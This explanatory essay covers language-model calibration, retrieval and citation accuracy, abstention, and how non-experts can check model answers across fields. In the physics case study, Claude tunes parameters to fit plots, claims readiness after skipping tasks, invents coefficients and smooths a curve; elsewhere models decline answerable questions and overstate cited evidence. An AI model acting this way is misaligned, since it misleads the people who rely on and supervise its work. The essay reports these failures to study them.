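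Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Strong models usually gave about 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, which is right for a guess among four options. But five of the 15 models did worse overall than random guessing would have, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer ones, scored 0.367. Models can therefore be well calibrated, but newer ones aren't always. The unknowable questions were also easy to recognise as unknowable, but a model may find it harder to recognise that it doesn't know a thinly documented fact.

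How well a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones varies between subjects. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models 1,500 MMLU questions and measured this ability, called discrimination, from their stated confidence. Discrimination averaged 75% in applied and professional subjects but about 66% in natural science and formal reasoning. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, since the models made the most mistakes in the applied subjects. All of these are exam subjects with plenty of training text, so the differences could be larger across science as a whole.

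Cacioli also found that newer models can improve in two ways. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of the confident mistakes that Gemma 3 27B had made, but it was hardly less confident about the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Claude Opus 4.1's confident mistakes, but its average confidence in those that remained fell from 89% to 81%. Someone working in a field that the newer model still knows little about would benefit more from this drop in confidence.

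Other studies give mixed evidence on whether models can judge their own answers as well on new material. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested five models on common misconceptions, academic subjects and specialised medical questions. The models' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well when the subject matter was more specialised. However, a model can rank its answers well and still be far too confident about all of them.

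*Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that translating questions into an underrepresented language hardly affected GPT-5.4's calibration, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 became somewhat worse calibrated on factual questions. Translation makes the wording less familiar but leaves the required facts the same, so it doesn't test the effect of less familiar facts. The paper also found that models reported higher confidence when they hallucinated than when they made reasoning mistakes. Before answering, they gave an average confidence of 84% on questions they then hallucinated on. If fields with little training data mainly cause hallucinations, they may produce the type of mistake that models are worst at detecting.

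Signs of confidence inside a model also seem to depend on the type of task. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to read a model's confidence from its internal numbers. A method trained on one type of task (factual recall, logic or mathematics) did not work reliably on the other two. A question that crosses fields may involve all three.

The phrases a model uses to express confidence are also inconsistent across sets of questions. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. Liu and Cohan estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the new answers contradicted it, then calculated the average confidence behind each phrase. When they used GPT-5's averages from one set to predict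 its confidence on new questions, the typical error was 11 points within the same set and 26 points on a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 8 and 12 points respectively.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that when a model used a given phrase to express its confidence, the share of its answers that were right varied between sets of questions, roughly in line with the model's overall accuracy. So a chemist who has learned that a model is usually right when it writes "I think" about chemistry can't assume the same when it writes "I think" about soil fungi.

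## Who catches the error when the user is also outside the field?

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide in an unfamiliar field, so somebody has to check the answer. The user is the obvious person to do this, but people often ask a model about another field because they don't know it well. *Opportunities and challenges of generative AI in the research lifecycle* (Sadeghi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers new to a field may not even know which questions to ask.

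Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, give an example from research on gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime that the LIGO observatory detects. They asked several models to write up, for a physics journal, the supposed discovery of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling towards each other. A neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models caught this error. None caught the second error, which was that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy black hole because the signal's frequency would be too low.

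This test was informal, and a model may be less likely to dispute a finding when asked to write it up. Still, a chemist who read one of those manuscripts would probably not have known that the event was impossible.

### Epistemic trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts in one field pass judgement in another where they lack competence. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical studies found no such benefits.

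Ballantyne holds that competence in a field requires both enough of its evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Many interdisciplinary questions need evidence or skills from several fields, so even careful researchers can easily trespass. Those who realise they are trespassing have a reason to be less confident, unless they have a good defence. They might argue that the other field has nothing relevant to add, that their own evidence already settles the question, or that their skills carry over, but Ballantyne thinks these defences seldom work.

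He supports his doubts about skills with psychological research. In one experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare that had the same structure. People also apply skills where they don't belong. In another study, researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number.

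The idea of trespassing only partly fits a person who relies on a language model. Ballantyne objects to confident opinions, not to investigation, so just asking a model about another field isn't trespassing. Accepting an expert's word isn't either, since *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes trespassers as experts who rely on their own assessment instead of testimony. A physicist who believes a model's answer about biology may therefore resemble one who believes a biologist, if the model is reliable on biology.

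But the physicist has to decide whether it is. The same paper argues that non-experts who try to choose between disagreeing experts are about as unreliable as trespassers, because interpreting credentials, agreement and track records takes expertise. For example, a motorist can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, define trespassing more broadly, as using one's own assessment of the evidence to give an opinion outside one's expertise. By that definition, a user trespasses when they read a model's explanation, find it convincing and repeat the conclusion.

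### Judging an answer by its explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people in the United States could judge such explanations. Most of the participants lacked expertise in the subjects. Each saw 40 questions with a model's responses and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions came from MMLU or a trivia quiz, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all now old. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

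Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. When they read the models' usual explanations, they scored only 59% to 60% at telling right answers from wrong ones, where guessing would score 50%. The models' own token probabilities scored 75% to 78%, so they contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at spotting the wrong ones. Across the three models, participants' discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

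Participants paid attention to those phrases. When the researchers analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's token probabilities, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But this did not help them answer the questions. Across the two experiments with GPT-3.5, participants got 51% of the multiple-choice questions right and the model got 52%. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the rejected answer was right 39% of the time. An outsider who correctly suspects an error may still need someone else to find the right answer.

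Participants who thought they knew a subject were not significantly better at judging the models' answers on it. But they were members of the public rating their own knowledge. A scientist from a neighbouring field might do better, but the study didn't test that.

### Relying on confident wording

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured how often confidently worded answers are wrong and how often people accept such wording. The study gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models about 7,500 MMLU questions in each of five languages. The models had to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt, and human raters or classifiers trained on their ratings scored how strong each phrase was.

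In a separate experiment, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages, French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in that language and 30 in English, along with only the opening words of a model's response, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer.

| Language | Strongly worded answers that were wrong, GPT-4o | Strongly worded answers that were wrong, Llama 3.1 8B | How often people relied on strong wording |
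|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 38% | 66% |
| French | 16% | 63% | 55% |
| German | 15% | 77% | 62% |
| Japanese | 15% | 70% | 79% |

In English, about 11 of every 100 strongly worded answers from GPT-4o were wrong. If people relied on 66% of those answers, they would accept about 7 errors. In Japanese, the same calculation gives about 12 errors for GPT-4o and 55 for Llama 3.1 8B.

These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different sets of questions and the participants never saw the actual answers. Multiplying the rates assumes that people are as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. This assumption is unrealistic when an answer is obviously absurd, but more plausible when the user knows nothing about the subject.

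Hedging didn't always make people cautious. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, whose speakers routinely hedge more. Rathi and colleagues expect the effect of hedges to vary with topic and setting too. If so, an outsider could misjudge how much doubt a word like "may" expresses in another discipline. They also note that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones, and that models rarely express confidence unless asked.

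### Schwartz supervises Claude in his own field

By contrast, the physicist Matthew Schwartz deliberately chose a problem he could have solved himself when he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. *Vibe physics* describes the calculation, which concerns collisions between electrons and positrons. The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of the resulting spray of particles. The usual approximations break down at one point in its distribution, called the Sudakov shoulder, and the aim was to correct the prediction there.

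After three days, Claude had written a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots. When Schwartz read it closely, he found Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. The table lists some of the problems. The last column is an estimate, since nobody gave the draft to an outsider.

| Problem | What Schwartz did | Would an outsider have caught it? |
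|---|---|---|
| Claude skipped 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage and announced that it was ready for the second | Pointed out the missing tasks | Yes, by checking the plan |
| Formulas in the draft did not match Claude's own notes | Told Claude to compare them file by file | Yes, by giving the same instruction |
| Documents meant to verify the results contained invented coefficients | Challenged Claude, which admitted that they were not in the paper | Probably, by comparing the documents |
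| Claude stated without proof how low-energy radiation changes the C-parameter | Told it to start again from first principles | Perhaps, by asking for every derivation |
| Claude left one of three sources of uncertainty out of a plot and smoothed the curve | Decided to check every step himself | Probably not, because the plot looked excellent |
| The central formula was wrong | Spent hours confirming the error, then told Claude which part to derive again | Almost certainly not |
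| Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed some of the same terms | Found them by going through the calculation | Almost certainly not |

The most serious error was in the central formula, because all the later results depended on it. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. It looked so natural that Schwartz missed the error at first. Once he found it, a short instruction was enough for Claude to correct the formula and redo the calculation. But Claude could not tell on its own that the formula needed correcting, and an outsider wouldn't have known what instruction to give.

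Claude also didn't know which checks physicists normally run on such a result. One is to see whether the new formula agrees with simpler, established calculations where both apply. Each check that Schwartz suggested exposed mistakes, and Claude completed each one in about five minutes. An outsider could have asked for the same checks, but only after someone who knew the field had listed them.

Asking other models helped, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. But agreement between models can be misleading. If three models each missed 10% of errors independently, all three would miss only 1 in 1,000, but models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to miss some of the same errors. Here, none of the three seemed able to apply a standard procedure for removing infinities from the calculation.

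Even with all this checking, the project took two weeks, and Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months without AI. This is one physicist's account of one project, and Anthropic published it. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the remaining ones are no easier for an outsider to see.

### Is a working knowledge enough?

A much larger study suggests that users may not need to be leading experts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and rated each user's expertise in the task, which could be quite different from their programming expertise. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules a Python script had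 to follow.

The strictest measure of success required both a judgement that the user had achieved their goal and firm evidence, such as passing tests. These are the results after adjustment for differences such as the type and value of the work:

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
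| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate level, and the gap between intermediate users and experts was modest. After running into trouble, experts achieved success with firm evidence 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Occupation mattered less than expertise. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those run by people in software-related jobs met the strictest standard, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

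This is encouraging for researchers willing to learn the basics of another field. But Claude judged both the users' expertise and their success, and the two measures overlap because asking Claude to verify its work made a user look more expert and could also produce the evidence that counted as success. The study also couldn't detect errors that nobody noticed. A novice who accepted a flawed analysis might have counted as a success, so the true gap could be larger than reported.

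Software errors also show up quickly, because a faulty program often crashes or fails a test. The mistake in Schwartz's central formula produced no such signal, and even an expert had trouble finding it. Working knowledge may therefore be enough for many coding tasks but not for research.

### What an outsider can check

Users outside the field can still check a model's work in some ways, such as by running its code. But a program can run perfectly and still answer the wrong question, which could happen to an economist who asks for "fixed effects."

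Errors are easier to catch in formal proofs, because a computer can check every step. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A user without the years of training needed to follow such a proof can rely on the computer's check, but still has to make sure that the formal statement says what they meant. This is fairly easy for Fermat's theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. It is much harder when a theorem depends on pages of specialist definitions.

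Outsiders can also read the sources. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes an expert who checked whether a system's answers came from a paper's text or its figures, and whether it had referred to the right sections. A careful outsider could do much of this, but usually doesn't know which papers to ignore. Collins and colleagues say scientists learn that through long contact with other specialists. For example, an outsider checking a claim that vitamin C treats cancer would find real publications by a double Nobel laureate, and might not know to ignore them.

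The best option is often to ask a colleague in the other field. Ballantyne suggests that perhaps "we should never trespass alone", because a colleague can supply evidence, skills and criticism that the outsider lacks. He admits that this leaves a familiar problem, which is how a non-expert can tell whether the colleague's views are representative of the field. But a colleague who knows the subject can at least recognise an error such as an impossible neutron star, possibly within a few minutes.

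AI safety researchers study how people can supervise systems that know more than they do, a more general version of this problem called scalable oversight. In some experiments, non-experts try to get correct answers from a more knowledgeable model, and experts then grade the results. A researcher using a model in another field is in much the same position as those non-experts, and can usually find an expert to grade the answers. There will be no such expert for questions where models know more than every human specialist.

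## What reduces confident errors in unfamiliar fields?

Many confident errors begin with a missing fact, so one remedy is to give the model documents that contain it. If no document has the fact, the model needs an incentive to abstain. Someone still has to check the answers to catch the remaining errors.

### Finding the right document

Retrieval adds documents to the prompt so that the model predicts its answer from text that contains the relevant facts. Some search systems look for words that the question and the documents share. Others use dense retrieval, which turns both into lists of numbers and looks for the closest match in meaning.

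Both kinds do badly when the answer is in another field. In *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test from papers that had borrowed an idea from a different topic. One query describes the problem that led to diffusion models, which now generate images. The right result is a 1997 physics paper about moving a system from one equilibrium state to another.

The test has 1,300 queries in 26 fields. For each query, a search system ranks 151 papers, only one of which is right. The best of eleven systems put that paper in its top ten for 26% of the queries, compared with 7% for a random order. SPECTER2, a model trained on scientific papers, did so for only 9%.

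A language model that read the same 151 candidates put the right paper in its top ten 81% of the time, so the connections were detectable. Having a model rewrite the query as an imaginary passage answering the question raised the success rate of keyword search from 16% to 44%. The search tool DiscipLink works in much the same way. Training a search model on 10,573 examples of borrowed ideas raised its success rate to as much as 70%. But the right paper was always among the 151 candidates, and finding it among millions would probably be harder.

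Everyday wording can cause the same trouble within one subject. In *Where Does Retrieval Fail?*, Reza, Maria and Nimi (2026) tested searches of official farming advice in Bengali. Dense retrieval put the right document in its top ten for 97% of formally worded safety questions but only 9% of farmers' own questions. A farmer might ask about yellow leaves when the manual's term is Tungro virus. The two sets of questions also differed in content, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

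Researchers interviewed for *DeepConnect* (2026) described a similar problem when searching: familiar terms mostly brought up their own peers' work, while unfamiliar ones brought up too many irrelevant results. Models also have trouble writing their own queries. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, a model that doesn't recognise "MCP" as the Model Context Protocol might search for "Multi Client Persistence". In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), five of six search agents never found the key evidence in 52% to 64% of the cases they got wrong. All six used the same search system, and the paper attributes the failures to their queries.

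*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a paper may cite the work it applies even when the two use very different words, so following citations can turn up work that a keyword search might miss. It also recommends searching repeatedly and deliberately looking for opposing evidence.

### When the source does not support the claim

A model can find a good source and still misreport it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked citations in research reports that 14 models wrote using web search. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page. But the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

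When models could search more, their sources supported a smaller share of their claims. For GPT-5.4, the share was 79% with a limit of two tool calls, such as searches, 46% with a limit of 10, and 17% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The figures vary partly because some tests are stricter than others. Onweller and colleagues, for instance, applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which probably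 lowered the scores they reported.

A report can also cite real evidence for each part of a conclusion and still overstate the whole. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had a model compare the main claims in research reports with the documents they cited. On the largest set of questions, the model rated 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's claims as materially overstated, 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of these ratings of overstatement, so the true rates may be lower.

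The models had often not read what they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of its cited documents and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. They worked mainly from the snippets in search results, which may leave out a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave the two models the full text of those documents, instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or both. This table shows the share of claims that were still materially overstated:

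| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking older models for accuracy usually made their summaries broader. The instructions worked better here, especially when the models had the full text.

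Even an answer with many links may draw partly on what the model learned in training. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that answers mixed information from cited pages, uncited search results, and training.

### Making "I don't know" worth saying

When no available document has the answer, the model should abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, which is more than abstaining scores. Developers who use such tests to train or compare models will favour the ones that guess. Search doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when a search finds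 nothing.

Their solution is to state a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. One that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer.

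Because each question states its threshold, a model can adjust its caution to how much harm an error would do. But telling the model the rule doesn't correct its misjudgment of how likely it is to be right. If it is 85% confident in a sparsely covered field but right only 55% of the time, it will answer every question and lose an average of 0.8 points on each.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports on training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on school mathematics problems with penalties for wrong answers. With a penalty of about 3, the model still answered 94% of the problems, because training had raised its accuracy above the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile. With a penalty of about 9, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77% to 80%, and it stopped answering. It could presumably have answered some of the easier problems with more than 90% accuracy, so it gave up useful answers along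 with the risky ones.

### How well do models abstain?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with no proper answer. In one, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog without saying what it weighs. Other questions rest on false premises or concern things nobody knows.

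Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24% in two models, which often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

A carefully written system prompt increased abstention, and newer studies also find that small changes can help. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that telling a reasoning model it may abstain substantially changes when it abstains. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers offered Claude agents the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer". With this option, a measure of how much the agents' answers reflected the removal of their data rose from 0.25 to 0.44. Training can also help. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding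 models for noticing missing information improved abstention in four model families.

Most of these experiments concern information missing from the question, which is different from knowledge missing from the model. A model may learn to detect that a question omits the dog's weight but still fail to detect the gaps in its knowledge of soil fungi.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing models in an unfamiliar field. Eight models answered 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers, without search and with an option to abstain on each question. The table shows how four of them did when the right answer was among the options. The shares of right and wrong answers are calculated from the published rates, and the last column applies Kalai and colleagues' rule.

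| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score per 100 questions, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | +25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | −58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | −68 |

Sol ranks first and Astra last when only right answers count, but the penalty reverses the order. Because of its caution, Astra gave 24 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Sol, although some of Sol's were probably lucky guesses.

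Wilcox and colleagues also replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so abstaining became the only correct choice. Abstention rose by 5 percentage points on average. Only Astra and Fable 5.1 showed a statistically clear increase, of about 11 points each. Much of the abstention therefore seems to come from a general tendency not to answer, and the models seldom detected that every option was wrong. Models wrote the questions and no Arctic scientist checked them, so the answer key may contain errors.

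Models can be too cautious even when given documents. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 needlessly declined to answer 26% of the time and GPT-5 6.5%, though both models are now old.

How much caution a user wants depends on the question. Jackson and colleagues say that models should never make up facts, but that in other work, such as coding, an attempt that may fail can be useful. A hypothesis that may be wrong can also be useful.

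### Checks outside the model

A proof checker, like the one that verified Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, tests every step but takes the assumptions as given. If the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, so the checker will accept a valid proof of a false statement. In work between fields, a more likely problem is that the assumptions are consistent but don't describe the target field's question.

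Suppose an avalanche researcher wants to use the mathematics behind CT scanners to find how deep a weak layer lies in the snow. The researcher puts an X-ray source above the snow and detectors underneath. If the snow consists of flat layers with thicknesses h₁, h₂ and so on, and absorptions f₁, f₂ and so on, a beam at an angle θ to the perpendicular gives

total absorption = (f₁h₁ + f₂h₂ + …) / cos θ

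Changing the order of the layers doesn't change this total at any angle, so the measurements can't show whether the weak layer is 20 cm or 80 cm down. Radon's solution is still correct, and a proof checker would accept a proof of it. But the solution requires totals along lines in every direction, and this arrangement has no lines that run along the layers.

Exact programs, like those in BootLoops, have the same limit. A test on a case with a known answer is more likely to expose the problem. The researcher could simulate two snowpacks, one with the weak layer at 20 cm and the other at 80 cm, and see that both give identical measurements.

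Schwartz had Claude test each new routine on known cases before adding it to the toolkit. BootLoops also checks some results with programs that share no code, so one bug is unlikely to affect both. But a known case tests only the conditions someone thought to include. For example, a method that passes a test on simulated dry snow could still fail on real snow that contains meltwater.

### Experts and model critics

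Someone who knows snow would think of meltwater. In Schwartz's own projects, James O'Dwyer and Michael Desai changed the questions Claude was working on, and Schwartz found an error that three models had missed. These are only a few cases, but they involve the kind of mistake programs can't catch.

An easier option is to ask a model to act as a critic from the target field. For *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie interviewed three scientists who had tried Anthropic's research assistant. Early users had asked for a button that makes it review its own work sceptically. Neuroscientist Stephen Francis, one of those users, said this noticeably improved its accuracy. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute still had to check the assistant's literature reviews carefully for mistakes, and thought it needed to get better at judging the quality of papers.

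An experiment by Singha Roy and colleagues suggests that models improve their reports more when they revise them using evidence from the cited documents. When Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their own reports with no new information, their scores on experts' marking criteria rose by only 0.4 and 1.1 points, from 68 and 64. In another version, one agent searched the cited documents for evidence supporting each claim and a second looked for evidence against it. Revising with that evidence raised the scores by 4.4 and 12.0 points. The revised reports were also two to three times as long as the originals, which may have helped them meet more of the criteria.

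None of these studies compared a specialist from the target field with a model playing that role, so the table below is a judgement, based on the cases above, about which errors each check is suited to.

| Check | Errors it can catch | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A step that doesn't follow | Whether the assumptions fit the real problem |
| Exact program | Arithmetic and rounding errors | Whether the equation is the right one |
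| Test with a known answer | A method that fails on a simple case | Whether the case resembles real data |
| Reading the cited passage | A claim the source doesn't support | Whether specialists trust the source |
| Model critic with documents | Overstated conclusions | Mistakes that the models share |
| Expert in the source field | Misuse of the borrowed method | Whether the result matters in the target field |
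| Expert in the target field | A wrong question or an overlooked convention | Subtle errors in the borrowed method |

### One question from start to finish

The avalanche researcher might combine these remedies in the steps below. The evidence for the steps comes from separate studies, so nobody knows how much the whole procedure would reduce errors.

| Step | In the avalanche example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
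| 1. Describe the problem without jargon | Given totals along straight lines through snow, find the absorption at each depth; say where the detectors can go | Judgement |
| 2. Have a model write an imaginary answer, then search with its terms | This may turn up "tomography" and "Radon transform" | Evidence from Jung and colleagues, on a small pool of papers |
| 3. Give the model the full papers and ask it to match its claims to them | Ask for results against the idea as well as for it | Evidence from Singha Roy and colleagues |
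| 4. Tell the model it may say that the papers don't settle a point | The papers may not say how far apart to put detectors for snow | Evidence that permission changes behaviour; judgement about how cautious to be |
| 5. Read the passage behind each important claim | Check any figure for resolution or spacing | Evidence from Onweller and colleagues that many claims lack support; judgement about which ones matter |
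| 6. Test a case with a known answer | Simulate weak layers at 20 cm and 80 cm | Established practice for calculations; judgement about whether the simulation is realistic |
| 7. Ask an expert in each field | Ask an imaging physicist about the beams and another avalanche researcher about the snow | Judgement, supported by a few cases |

In this example the idea fails at step 6, before the researcher takes up an expert's time or buys equipment. The researcher could then return to step 1 with a different arrangement, such as a source in one snow pit and detectors in another, so that the beams would run along the layers and measure each one separately.
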